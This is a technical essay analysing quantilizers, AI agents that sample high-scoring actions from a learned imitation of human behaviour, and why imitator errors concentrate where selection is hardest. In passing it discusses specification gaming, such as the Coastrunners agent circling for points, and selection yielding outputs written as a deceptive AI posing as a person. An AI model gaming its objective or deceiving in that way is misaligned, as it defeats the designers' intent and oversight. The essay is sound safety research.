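# Why high-utility actions tend to lie where an imitator is least accurate

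## What a quantilizer does with a learned imitator

A quantilizer is a proposed AI agent that starts from a distribution of acceptable actions, keeps the few per cent of it that score highest on the agent's objective, and picks one of those at random. An ordinary optimizer looks for the single highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor developed the idea in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and presented it in a workshop paper, *Quantilizers* (2016).

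The objectives that designers write down leave things out, and strong optimization exploits the gaps. Quantilizers are designed to limit this. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of the boat-racing game Coastrunners, where a learning agent got its best score by circling one spot and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. An agent that has to stay close to what people do in a boat race is much less likely to find such a strategy.

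The usual suggestion is to learn a quantilizer's distribution of acceptable actions from people. But the actions that score best may be ones that people rarely or never take. A model trained on human behavior has little data about such actions, so its mistakes may be concentrated among the actions that the quantilizer selects. This argument contains several claims, and separating them requires some definitions.

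### Definitions

The *demonstrator* is the person or group whose recorded actions supply the training data. The *imitator* is a model that learns from those records to predict what the demonstrator would do, and it can produce actions by sampling from its predictions. This method, called imitation learning, can pick up behaviour that nobody knows how to write down as a rule. The robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. According to the survey, every version of the method is limited because training covers the situations in the demonstrations but not the unfamiliar ones that the model's own errors lead to.

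A quantilizer selects actions from a probability distribution called the *base distribution*. According to MIRI's *New paper*, the note that announced Taylor's work, her example is a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. In principle, the weights could come from the demonstrator's true distribution, but nobody knows it, so in practice they come from the imitator's estimate.

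*Proxy utility* is the score that ranks the actions, and it only approximates what the designers want. Carey writes true performance as U\* = U + I, where U is the explicit reward and I is everything the designers left out of it.

A quantilizer has a parameter q between 0 and 1. It ranks actions by proxy utility, collects them from the best down until their total probability under the base distribution is q, and samples from that collection. Every action above the cut-off gets probability D(a)/q, where D(a) is its probability under the base distribution. Actions below the cut-off get zero, and an action that straddles it gets the remaining probability. A 0.1-quantilizer thus samples from the top 10 per cent of the base distribution, ranked by proxy utility. A 1-quantilizer only imitates, and as q shrinks towards zero the agent approaches a maximizer over the actions with nonzero probability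 under the base distribution. The actions whose proxy utility lies above a high threshold form the *upper tail*, and a quantilizer with a small q draws all its actions from there.

### The 1/q ceiling

Quantilizers are of interest because a q-quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. This bound follows directly from the formula. The ratio of the quantilizer's probability to the base probability is 1/q for actions above the cut-off and zero for actions below it. The action at the cut-off gets the leftover probability, which is at most D(a)/q because the collected actions together have a base probability of at least q.

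The limit on how often a quantilizer takes each action also limits its expected harm. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then the quantilizer's expected cost, Σ Q(a)c(a), is at most (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a). The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times. The bound holds even if nobody knows what c is, so it covers side effects that no designer thought of. Taylor showed that quantilizing gets the most proxy utility available under such a bound.

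A quantilizer's guarantee depends on two conditions. First, the missing part of the reward, I, must have an upper limit. Carey shows that if unusual choices can forfeit unlimited benefits that the proxy ignores, quantilizers lose their guarantee and only pure imitation keeps one. Second, the quantilizer must give no probability to actions that the base distribution D never includes. Demonstrations limit hidden costs only for actions the demonstrator sometimes takes, so if a strategy gives any probability to an action with D(a) = 0, some hidden cost consistent with the demonstrations makes its expected performance arbitrarily bad.

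A quantilizer cannot break that second rule with respect to its own base distribution. But if that distribution comes from an imitator instead of the human demonstrator, the guarantee is relative to the imitator. The quantilizer may then take an action that the demonstrator never takes, as long as the imitator gives it some probability. The chance of this is bounded by a multiple of the imitator's probability for the action, but not by any multiple of the demonstrator's, which is zero.

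### A worked example with five actions

Suppose there are five possible actions, A to E, in order of increasing proxy utility. The demonstrator never does E. The imitator has learned the demonstrator's habits well, but gives E a probability of a little over one per cent.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Imitator | 60% | 29% | 9% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

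This imitator is excellent by ordinary standards, with only 1.1 percentage points of probability in the wrong place. *KL divergence*, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, is the average evidence per action, in bits or nats, that distinguishes the two. Here the demonstrator's distribution diverges from the imitator's by about 0.016 bits, so an observer would need about sixty of the demonstrator's actions to get one bit of evidence that they did not come from the imitator.

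At q = 0.02, the top 2 per cent of the imitator's distribution consists of E (1.1 percentage points) and D (0.9 percentage points), so the quantilizer picks E 55 per cent of the time and D 45 per cent. The same quantilizer would choose D and C equally often, and never E, if its base were the demonstrator's true distribution.

| q | Ceiling (1/q) | Quantilizer on the imitator | Quantilizer on the true human distribution |
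|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | E 1.1%, D 0.9%, the rest A to C | D 1%, the rest A to C |
| 0.1 | 10 | E 11%, D 9%, C 80% | D 10%, C 90% |
| 0.05 | 20 | E 22%, D 18%, C 60% | D 20%, C 80% |
| 0.02 | 50 | E 55%, D 45% | D 50%, C 50% |
| 0.01 | 100 | E 100% | D 100% |

E is an *invented action*, meaning that the imitator gives it noticeable probability although the demonstrator would practically never take it. The *error share* is the fraction of selected actions that are invented. In this example it rises from 1.1 per cent to 100 per cent as q falls from 1 to 0.01. The *relative error* is the imitator's error on a probability divided by the true probability. It is about 3 per cent for B and 10 per cent for D, but has no finite value for E because E's true probability is zero.

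The imitator gives E a probability of 1.1 per cent, and the 0.02-quantilizer can raise that at most fifty times, to 55 per cent. Suppose E does 100 units of damage and the other actions do none. The imitator would then cause 1.1 units on average and the quantilizer 55, which is the most the bound allows. The demonstrator would cause none, so no multiple of the demonstrator's expected damage is an upper bound on the quantilizer's.

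The same gap appears in KL divergence. A q-quantilizer diverges from its base distribution by at most log₂(1/q) bits, which is 5.6 bits for q = 0.02. Its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite, because it takes an action the demonstrator never takes. Departures from the base distribution compound over successive choices, so two choices at q = 0.125 can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as frequent as it would be under the base distribution. A *KL budget* limits this by capping an agent's total KL divergence from the base distribution over an episode, but if the base distribution is the imitator, the budget does not limit divergence from the human.

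### Three links in the argument

The example was built to go wrong. For real quantilizers to go wrong in the same way, three things have to be true:

1. Actions that score very high are rare in human data.
2. The imitator's relative error is largest on rare actions.
3. The imitator's errors fall among high-scoring actions more than human actions do.

All of them are necessary, as small changes to the example show. Suppose A, the demonstrator's habitual choice, scores highest and E scores slightly lower, but still above B, C and D. The imitator is as wrong about E as before. A 0.02-quantilizer now picks A every time, because the demonstrator chooses A often enough to fill the top 2 per cent. No value of q makes the quantilizer pick E more than 1.8 per cent of the time.

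Next, if we restore the original ranking but give the imitator the same relative error everywhere, say 3 per cent, E gets no probability because its true probability is zero. Even if the imitator overestimates D, the quantilizer picks D 51.5 per cent of the time instead of 50, which is a small error.

In the final case, the imitator keeps all its original mistakes, but E scores worst of the five actions. At q = 0.02 the quantilizer chooses D 45 per cent of the time and C 55 per cent, and never chooses E. The imitator alone would take E about once in ninety actions, so selection removes this error and makes the quantilizer closer to the human in this respect than plain imitation is. In the intermediate case, where invented actions score about as well as human ones on the whole, selection leaves the error share roughly unchanged.

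The worry requires more than a poor imitator and a rare optimum. The imitator's errors must also fall on high-utility actions. This third condition doesn't follow from the other two, because rare human actions include blunders as well as very good choices, and a model that is wrong about rare actions in general could be wrong mostly about the blunders. It probably gets the least attention of the three, perhaps because the others seem to imply it.

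The rarity of high-scoring actions also affects whether a quantilizer is worth using. In the 2019 post *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that the method beats imitation when some actions are "pretty common" and still do much better than the average demonstration. Each halving of q doubles the worst-case hidden cost, so the gain in proxy utility has to come before q gets very small. If it does, the quantilizer can use a moderate q and avoid the part of the distribution where a one per cent error in the imitator can dominate the selection.

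An imitator can estimate the probability of a rare action accurately. If a demonstrator settles some choice by rolling two dice and does something odd on a double six, the odd action has a probability of one in thirty-six, and a model that has understood the dice can get that figure almost exactly right. An imitator can also be badly wrong about something the demonstrator does every day. A quantilizer with a tiny q selects improbable actions by design. If the imitator were perfect, a one-in-a-million quantilizer would choose from the best millionth of human plans, which might be strange but would all be things the demonstrator might really have done. The 1/q ceiling already accounts for the rarity of these plans, but not for an imitator that assigns a probability of one in a million to something the demonstrator would never do.

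### How the idea developed

Learning the base distribution from people goes back to Taylor's 2016 paper, which suggests training a model on human actions. MIRI already warned in its announcement that the method depends strongly on how one specifies the distribution, but it was concerned more with the consequences of ordinary actions than with estimation errors. It mentioned repeated games and cases where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

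Taylor's post *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, on ways of mixing imitation with score-maximizing, gives a clearer example of what a learned distribution can get wrong. Suppose a human and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI cannot use the human's method. An imitator trained on the human's solutions will produce grids that look like human attempts and are usually wrong. A quantilizer built on this imitator will also usually fail unless q is very low. If one in a thousand of the imitator's grids were correct, a 0.02-quantilizer would return a correct grid one time in twenty.

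The Sudoku example shows a different kind of failure from the worry about rare actions, though people often cite the two together. The human routinely solves the puzzle, so the high-scoring action is common in the data. It is rare only under the imitator, which lacks the ability to solve the puzzle. More demonstrations of the same kind may not help much. The quantilizer performs worse, but nothing in the example makes it take an action that no human would take.

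In a comment on a newsletter that summarised Taylor's paper and Carey's 2019 post, a reader asked where the spread in a human base distribution comes from. A very good model of a particular person in a particular situation might predict one action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer nothing to choose from. With a weaker model, any departure from that action would reflect the learning algorithm more than the person. Any small probability that an imitator assigns is therefore ambiguous. One per cent can mean that the demonstrator takes the action one time in a hundred, or that the demonstrator always or never takes it and the model is uncertain which. One reply suggested creating real spread by asking how the person's choice would change if the options came in a different order or the room were slightly colder. That works only as far as the imitator predicts those changes correctly.

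In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn considers using a language model as a quantilizer's base distribution. His quantilizer prompts the model for a good person's plan, samples many times and returns the best result. He argues that the harder it selects, the less human the samples become. A model that would normally write as a capable living biologist might write as one too brilliant to exist, or as a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Even a perfect imitator would produce some of this shift, because hard selection picks out improbable outputs. It would not write as the deceptive AI, though, since no person in the intended base distribution behaves like that. Hard selection would favour such outputs only if they scored better than human ones, which Jermyn finds plausible but does not try to establish.

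Literal quantilizers remain mostly theoretical, as LessWrong's *Quantilization* page notes, but developers commonly use a close relative. They fine-tune language models to raise a reward while a KL penalty holds them near a reference model. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) analyzes a version of this training that replaces each reward by its rank among the reference model's outputs. It shows that an output gains probability only if it ranks above a certain percentile, which is roughly the top 5 per cent when the penalty weight is 0.01. This cut-off is softer than a quantilizer's, but it also depends on a model, so the reference model's errors about people carry over. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about this problem for an idealized imitator that cannot rule out actions its demonstrator would never take.

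## Why rare actions are hard to estimate from demonstrations

A q-quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the imitator does. Its ceiling relative to the demonstrator also depends on the imitator's relative error. If the imitator overestimates an action's probability by 30 per cent, the quantilizer can take that action up to 1.3/q times as often as the demonstrator does. An overestimate of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters for an action that the demonstrator takes half the time, but it raises the ceiling elevenfold for an action that the demonstrator takes once in 10,000 times. The second step in the argument is that relative errors are largest on rare actions, and much of the case for this step requires only counting.

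### Counting

Consider an imitator that only counts, so that each action's probability is its share of the records. In n independent demonstrations, a set of actions with total probability q turns up about qn times. The count varies from one batch of records to the next with a standard deviation of √(nq(1−q)). Dividing this by qn gives the relative standard error, √((1−q)/(qn)). With 10,000 demonstrations the figures are:

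| Probability of the set (q) | Expected appearances | Relative standard error | Chance of no appearance | Demonstrations needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 10% | practically 0 | about 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 32% | 0.005% | about 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100% | 37% | about 1 million |

For small q, the error depends almost entirely on qn, the expected number of appearances, so a quantilizer with a q ten times smaller needs ten times as many demonstrations for the same precision.

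The table understates the error because it treats the whole set as one item, while a quantilizer chooses among the individual actions in it. If the top 1 per cent consists of fifty equally common actions, each appears about twice on average in 10,000 records. The relative error on each is about 71 per cent, and about seven of the fifty never appear.

An action's absence from the demonstrations is weak evidence that the demonstrator would never take it. An action with a probability of 0.0003 in each demonstration has a 5 per cent chance of never appearing in 10,000 of them.

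The same arithmetic limits anyone who checks a model by sampling from it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that n samples are enough to estimate probabilities larger than about 1/n. For much rarer events the sample average is almost always zero, so a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ looks the same as 10⁻²⁰. To reach smaller probabilities, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities, which it does for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. This requires running the model many times, which nobody can do with a human demonstrator, so the demonstrator's probabilities have to be estimated from the records.

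### What the training loss constrains

Real imitators do more than count actions. They are usually trained to minimize their average log loss, the average of −ln D(a) over the demonstrator's recorded actions, where D(a) is the imitator's probability for action a. Apart from a constant that reflects the demonstrator's own variability, this is the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator, Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/D(a)), where p(a) is the demonstrator's probability for action a.

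The loss weights each action's term by its probability p(a), so errors on rare actions add little to it. A relative error e on an action of probability p adds roughly pe²/2 nats. A 50 per cent error on a one-in-10,000 action therefore adds about as much as a 0.7 per cent error on an action the demonstrator takes half the time. Any training method with limited data or a limited model will tend to get the common action right first.

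Invented actions have p(a) = 0, so they have no term in the sum, but the loss still penalizes them indirectly because the imitator's probabilities must add up to one. If invented actions have a total probability of ε, human actions have only 1−ε between them, and the KL divergence is at least −ln(1−ε), or about ε nats when ε is small. An imitator with a KL divergence of κ nats can therefore give invented actions a total probability of at most 1−e^(−κ), which is just under κ when κ is small. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) slightly overstates the problem when it concludes that the loss puts zero penalty on invented actions.

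That cap is too loose to protect a quantilizer with a small q. An imitator only 0.01 nats from the demonstrator is very good by ordinary standards, but it can still give invented actions almost 1 per cent of its probability, nearly enough to fill a 0.01-quantilizer's whole selection. If the divergence is κ nats, invented actions can make up at most κ/q of the selection. Keeping that limit at 10 per cent requires a divergence of 0.001 nats at q = 0.01 and 0.00001 nats at q = 0.0001.

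There is normally no way to check whether an imitator meets such a target. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that KL divergence from a data source cannot be estimated in general, because it depends on the source's unknown probabilities. We can measure loss on fresh records, but it combines the imitator's error with the demonstrator's variability. A loss of two nats could come from a perfect model of an erratic person or a flawed model of a steadier one.

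The problem is worse when a single action is a long output, such as a plan or an essay. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) considers a mixture that draws from a good model 1 per cent of the time and from a poor one otherwise. The mixture's log-likelihood is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, below the good model's. Over a thousand-word plan that is less than 0.005 nats per word, so the mixture's per-word loss can be close to the best possible even though 99 per cent of its plans come from the poor model. This shows only that such a model could exist, not that training tends to produce one.

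However, training favors giving some probability to actions the demonstrator never takes, because log loss penalizes near-zero estimates for rare actions more heavily. Suppose the demonstrator takes an action once in a thousand times and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a billion. This adds about 0.013 nats to the expected loss. Giving a probability of one in a thousand to an action the demonstrator never takes adds only 0.001 nats. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) explains that a language model can avoid the large penalty by working out exactly which words cannot occur, which is difficult, or by hedging, which means giving some probability to words in contexts where they may never occur. Hedging is the more likely outcome when training passes over the data only once, since every step then uses text that is new to the model.

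The loss does more to prevent omissions. Chen and colleagues show that the share of the demonstrator's behavior that an imitator underestimates by a factor of N or more is at most the KL divergence divided by ln(N/e). At 0.1 nats, no more than 2.8 per cent of what the demonstrator does can be underestimated a hundredfold. These omissions reduce a quantilizer's performance by removing good human actions from the base distribution, but they don't lead it to do anything a human wouldn't do. Still, when Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, coverage of the demonstrator's responses sometimes got worse even as the KL divergence kept improving.

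A counting imitator estimates each action's probability by its frequency in the records. If an action has probability p and there are fewer than 1/p records, the action may well never appear, and the imitator then gives it zero probability. Chen and colleagues note that this makes the expected KL divergence, the standard measure of error, infinite. But a quantilizer built on this imitator takes only recorded actions. Making the divergence finite requires giving some probability to unrecorded actions, and it is hard to decide which ones and how much.

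### Missing mass and the Good-Turing estimate

*Missing mass* is the total true probability of all the actions that the records do not contain. The standard way to estimate it is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It divides the number of actions that appear exactly once by the number of records. If 400 actions each appear once among 10,000 records, about 4 per cent of the demonstrator's future actions should be ones that are not in the records.

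This works because a record's action is absent from the other n−1 records exactly when it occurs once in the full set. The share of such records therefore equals, on average, the missing mass of a sample of n−1 records, which is the probability that the next record's action is new to the sample.

An action with probability x is absent from n records with probability (1−x)ⁿ, so on average it adds x(1−x)ⁿ to the missing mass, the total probability of actions absent from the records. This contribution is largest at x = 1/(n+1), because much more common actions almost always appear in the records and much rarer ones have little probability to add. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) applies this to situations. If each demonstration is a single decision in one of S possible situations, the chance that the next situation is missing from the records averages at most 4S/(9n),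 or 4.4 per cent with 1,000 situations and 10,000 records. The imitator has no record of how the demonstrator behaves in the missing situations, so even common actions can be hard to estimate there.

For any distribution, the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass has an absolute error on the order of 1/√n with high probability, if the n observations are independent draws from it. With 10,000 records, that is about one percentage point. This is acceptable if the missing mass is 4 per cent, but it gives no useful guarantee if the missing mass is 0.1 per cent, the scale at which a 0.001-quantilizer selects.

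Relative accuracy is impossible to guarantee when estimating the total probability of outcomes that don't appear in a sample. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) assume independent draws from a discrete distribution about which nothing else is known. They prove that for every estimator there is some distribution on which the relative error does not reliably shrink to zero, however large the sample grows.

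Their proof uses a list of ever rarer outcomes, arranged in pairs. Each pair has half the total probability of the pair before it. Within a pair, one outcome has three quarters of the probability and the other has one quarter, but nothing indicates which is which. Suppose the sample contains every outcome up to and including the first member of some pair, and nothing beyond it. If one unit is a quarter of that pair's probability, the missing mass (the total probability of outcomes not in the sample) is 7 units if the rarer member appeared and 5 units if the more common one did. The data are the same in both cases, so any estimate will be off by at least a sixth of the true value in one of them.

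The theorem is limited in practice. Mossel and Ohannessian prove only that a relative error above 0.01 per cent occurs with probability above 0.01 per cent, although they say they made no serious attempt to improve these constants. The result also concerns estimators that must work for every possible distribution, including strange ones. Good-Turing does achieve relative accuracy when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the probabilities of rarer outcomes fall off slowly, roughly as a power law. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, 2018) gives a simpler proof of the impossibility result and shows that Good-Turing is close to the best possible estimator for such tails. Light tails are also manageable if their form is known. Mossel and Ohannessian show that an estimator succeeds on geometric distributions, where each outcome is a fixed fraction as likely as the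 one before, because a single parameter determines the whole tail.

Human language is often heavy-tailed, so the theorem may not be much of an obstacle there. But a related result in the same paper bears more directly on quantilizers. Suppose each recorded action has a numerical score. Mossel and Ohannessian also prove that, without assumptions about the tail, no estimator can learn the probability that the next human action will beat every score so far to arbitrary relative accuracy. Records alone are therefore not enough to determine how often people would do better than their best recorded action.

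### Facts that appear only once

Good-Turing estimates the total probability of the unseen actions but does not identify them. An imitator that gives 4 per cent to unseen actions must divide it among particular candidates, some of which the demonstrator may never choose. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound on how much probability goes to such candidates. Their paper is about false statements by language models, but the definitions also apply to actions because, as Das and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Innovation*, the framework does not depend on what statements mean. A fact is any statement that the source of the data makes with positive probability, and a hallucination is any statement that the source never makes. If the source is a demonstrator, a hallucination is an action that the demonstrator never takes.

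The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The training documents are independent draws from a source that does not change.
- Each document contains at most one fact and no falsehoods.
- There are far more possible falsehoods than facts.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts, and they have the same expected probability. This is the *regularity* assumption.

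The bound also depends on calibration. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among the statements to which it gives a probability z, the average true probability is z. With probability at least 99 per cent, the model's rate of hallucination is then at least

(share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

A calibrated model must give unseen statements about as much total probability as they really have, and Good-Turing estimates that total from the facts seen once. Regularity means the model cannot tell which unseen statements are true. Nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that probability falls on falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala also describe an almost perfectly calibrated algorithm whose hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once, so the bound cannot be raised much in general.

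*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and that the training data contain no errors. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has just finished this kind of training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

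That figure holds only for very large datasets. The extended bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is 90 percentage points at 10,000 examples and about 1.5 at 100 million. Kalai and Vempala's original version subtracts 7 points at 10,000, so neither theorem guarantees anything about an imitator trained on 10,000 demonstrations of which 4 per cent are one-offs. The mechanism still operates at that scale, but the theorems don't prove how large its effect is.

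The bound from Kalai and colleagues requires only a weak form of calibration, in which the model's total probability for the outputs it rates above a certain threshold matches the source's total probability for them. If the totals differ, scaling the probabilities of those outputs up or down would reduce the training loss, so training that can make such adjustments removes the mismatch. A model that only replays random training records makes no errors but poorly estimates the source's distribution. Later training for accuracy can also reduce errors while worsening calibration. A quantilizer needs its base distribution to match human frequencies, so its imitator has to be a model to which the bound applies.

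Das and Srivastava show that if facts are sparse and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, even an uncalibrated model hallucinates with high probability if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. They also derive lower bounds on the error rate that do not weaken as the dataset grows, whereas Kalai and Vempala need the full regularity assumption for that. An imitator trained on more demonstrations may put less probability on unseen actions, but most of that probability will still fall on wrong actions as long as the imitator can't tell plausible unseen actions from implausible ones.

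Tests on actual models support the direction of the relationship more than the exact numbers. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to fit the bound as an equation, with coefficients for single-occurrence facts and miscalibration. The coefficients varied so much across model types, sizes and datasets that the study relied only on the qualitative pattern.

### Pooling evidence across actions

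The regularity assumption is the least plausible one for human behavior. It fits facts like the publication date of *The Shining*, an example from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). No rule determines the date, so a model can learn it only through repetition. But a model that has learned the rule for arithmetic can judge sums it has never seen, and Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for errors on such systematic facts. Their example of an arbitrary fact is who ate what for lunch and where, but even this becomes partly predictable if many people have regular habits. Most human actions probably lie between the arbitrary and the systematic.

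The top fraction q is rare as a set by definition, but the actions in it can be made of common parts. Suppose an errand has ten steps, and at each step the demonstrator chooses independently between two equally common options. Any particular sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so it appears about ten times in 10,000 records, and estimating its probability by counting whole sequences gives an error of 32 per cent. Each individual choice appears about 5,000 times, which gives an error of only 1 per cent. Multiplying the ten estimates gives the probability of the sequence to within about 3 per cent. An imitator that learns the steps can therefore be accurate about sequences it has never seen.

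The same multiplication can assign probability to actions the demonstrator never takes. Suppose the demonstrator does X on one errand in a hundred and Y on one in a hundred, but never does both. An imitator that treats the choices as independent will give doing both a probability of one in 10,000. At that rate, the pair would appear about once in 10,000 records on average, but there would be a 37 per cent chance of not seeing it at all. Its absence from the records therefore does little to correct the mistake. Pooling evidence makes rare actions easier to estimate, but it produces confident errors when the assumed pattern is wrong.

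Imitation-learning theory leads to the same conclusion when it assumes that the demonstrator belongs to a known set of candidate policies. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that log-loss training then approaches the demonstrator's distribution at a rate of log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of candidates and n is the number of demonstrations. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) restates the guarantee with a different constant. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025), Joshi, Li and colleagues give a bound of 6 ln(2|Π|/δ)/n, which holds with probability 1−δ and also caps the total probability of invented actions. For a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and 99 per cent confidence, the cap is 1.1 per cent. That limits a 0.1-quantilizer's error share to 11 per cent but does not limit a 0.01-quantilizer's.

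The guarantee is much weaker for large neural networks. If the candidates are all the settings of a network with a million 32-bit parameters, the bound guarantees nothing until there are more than about 130 million demonstrations. Networks often generalize much better than such worst-case bounds suggest, but the theory does not show that they will do so on rare actions. Joshi and colleagues also give an example in which training fails completely because the set of candidates is too broad. The demonstrator answers 0 to every yes-or-no question, but some candidates sometimes answer 1. Log-loss training matches the demonstrator on every recorded question but does not determine the answers to new ones, so a model with the best possible training loss can answer 1 to every new question.

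An imitator can also make large errors on common actions if it cannot represent a distinction that matters for them. Kalai and colleagues describe a language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, although the next word should be "her" in the first and "his" in the second. It is therefore wrong at least half the time on the pair, however often both sentences appear in its training data. The second link, from rarity to large errors, is therefore a tendency, since some rare actions are estimated accurately and some common ones are not.

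None of these bounds on invented actions depends on proxy utility. Shuffling the scores among the actions at random would not change any of the bounds, so they don't settle whether the third link holds.

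## When an imitator's errors score higher than human actions

A quantilizer never selects actions that score too low, so an imitator's invented actions matter only if they score high enough to compete with human ones. A simple model of the imitator shows how high that is.

### The error share

Suppose the imitator does what the demonstrator would do with probability 1−d, and produces an invented action with probability d. Let h(t) be the fraction of human actions whose proxy utility is above a threshold t, and let e(t) be the same fraction for invented actions. Under the imitator, human actions above t then have a total probability of (1−d)·h(t), and invented actions above t have d·e(t). A quantilizer whose cut-off is at t samples from both groups in proportion to their probability, so its error share is

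d·e(t) / [(1−d)·h(t) + d·e(t)].

The denominator is the total probability above the threshold, which is the quantilizer's q.

With d = 0.02, selection can take the error share almost anywhere:

| Human actions above t, h(t) | Invented actions above t, e(t) | Ratio e(t)/h(t) | q | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.98% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 1% | 20% | 20 | 1.4% | 29% |
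| 0.01% | 10% | 1,000 | 0.2% | 95% |

In the top row, few invented actions score well, and selection removes nine-tenths of the imitator's errors. If human and invented actions are equally likely to clear the threshold, the error share stays at 2 per cent, as in plain imitation. In the bottom row, one human action in 10,000 clears the threshold but one invented action in ten does, so nearly every action the quantilizer selects is one no human would take.

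The odds that a selected action is invented are d/(1−d) times the ratio e(t)/h(t). With d = 0.02, the odds before selection are 1 to 49, so a ratio of 49 makes half the selection invented. This is Bayes' rule, with a high score as evidence about whether an action is invented. Harder selection raises t, which increases the share of errors exactly when e(t)/h(t) grows with t.

A more accurate imitator would reduce the share of invented actions, but perhaps not by enough. If d in the bottom row were 0.002 instead of 0.02, invented actions would still make up two-thirds of the selection.

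The 1/q ceiling still caps the error share at d/q. Once q falls to d, that cap reaches 1 and no longer limits the share, so only the ratio can keep it down.

The model simplifies by assuming that the imitator gets the frequencies of all human actions right. Real imitators also misjudge rare human actions, which would distort the human part of the selection.

### Errors that are worse on average but more varied

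It is tempting to settle the question by asking whether the imitator's errors are good or bad on average. But the ratio depends on the upper tail, where the average can mislead. Suppose the scores of human actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while those of invented actions have mean −2 and standard deviation 2. A typical invented action is then worse than about 98 per cent of human ones. With d = 0.02:

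| Threshold t | q | Ratio e(t)/h(t) | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 0.32 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.42 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.0 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 4.6 | 8.6% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 43 | 47% |

Selection makes this agent more human than plain imitation would until q falls to about 2.3 per cent, and less human below that. If the invented actions kept their lower average but had the same spread as human actions, the ratio would keep falling as q shrank, and the error share at t = 2 would be about 0.003 per cent. With normal distributions, the group with the larger spread always dominates far enough into the upper tail, however low its average.

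Some people have suggested skipping the very top of the distribution, for example by sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles. This helps little here. Discarding everything above t = 3 from the top 16 per cent lowers the error share from 0.85 to 0.78 per cent, because few of the selected actions lie above that point.

### Why the ratio might grow

One reason to expect growth is that human skill has limits. If no human action scores above some t, then h(t) is zero, and if any invented actions score above t, a quantilizer with a small enough q selects only invented actions. How close people come to the best possible score varies by task, and some of the best measurements of this come from games with strong computer players.

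*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) raises a more general form of Adam Jermyn's worry that hard selection makes a language model's samples less human. It treats a language model as a predictor that infers which hidden states of the world most likely produced the text it has to continue. One of its main concerns is that such a model may predict the output of other AI systems without its users knowing. A very strong game of chess from 1990 almost certainly came from human players, but a game of that strength today may well have come from a computer. Suppose one human game in 10,000 reaches some very high level and one computer game in ten does. Even if computers play only 2 per cent of all games, they play about 95 per cent of the games at that level, as in the bottom row of the first table.

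An action that no human would take isn't necessarily harmful. A chess move beyond any human player may be a better move, in which case a quantilizer plays better by selecting it. The error share measures only how much of the selection falls outside the quantilizer's guarantee. Whether the invented actions are harmful depends on why they score well.

In online discussions of Goodhart's law (the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it), people also often argue that the highest-scoring plan is probably unfamiliar, because there are far more unfamiliar plans than familiar ones. This is persuasive for a maximizer but not for a quantilizer, which weighs actions by their probability instead of counting them. If all scores came from the same normal distribution, the best of a thousand familiar plans would score about 3.2 standard deviations above average and the best of a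 million unfamiliar ones about 4.9. For a quantilizer, if the two groups' scores have the same distribution, the error share stays at d whether there are a thousand unfamiliar plans or a million.

The argument works better when it is about the spread of scores. Designers often learn a scoring rule from human feedback, and many different rules fit the same feedback. Those rules mostly agree about plans like the ones people judged and disagree about other plans. An unfamiliar plan's score is therefore more likely to be far too high or far too low, which gives invented actions the wider spread in the second table. The forum post *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* adds that calibration can't fully fix this, because an agent can learn to lower its estimates after often seeing them come out too high, but it has little experience with extreme values.

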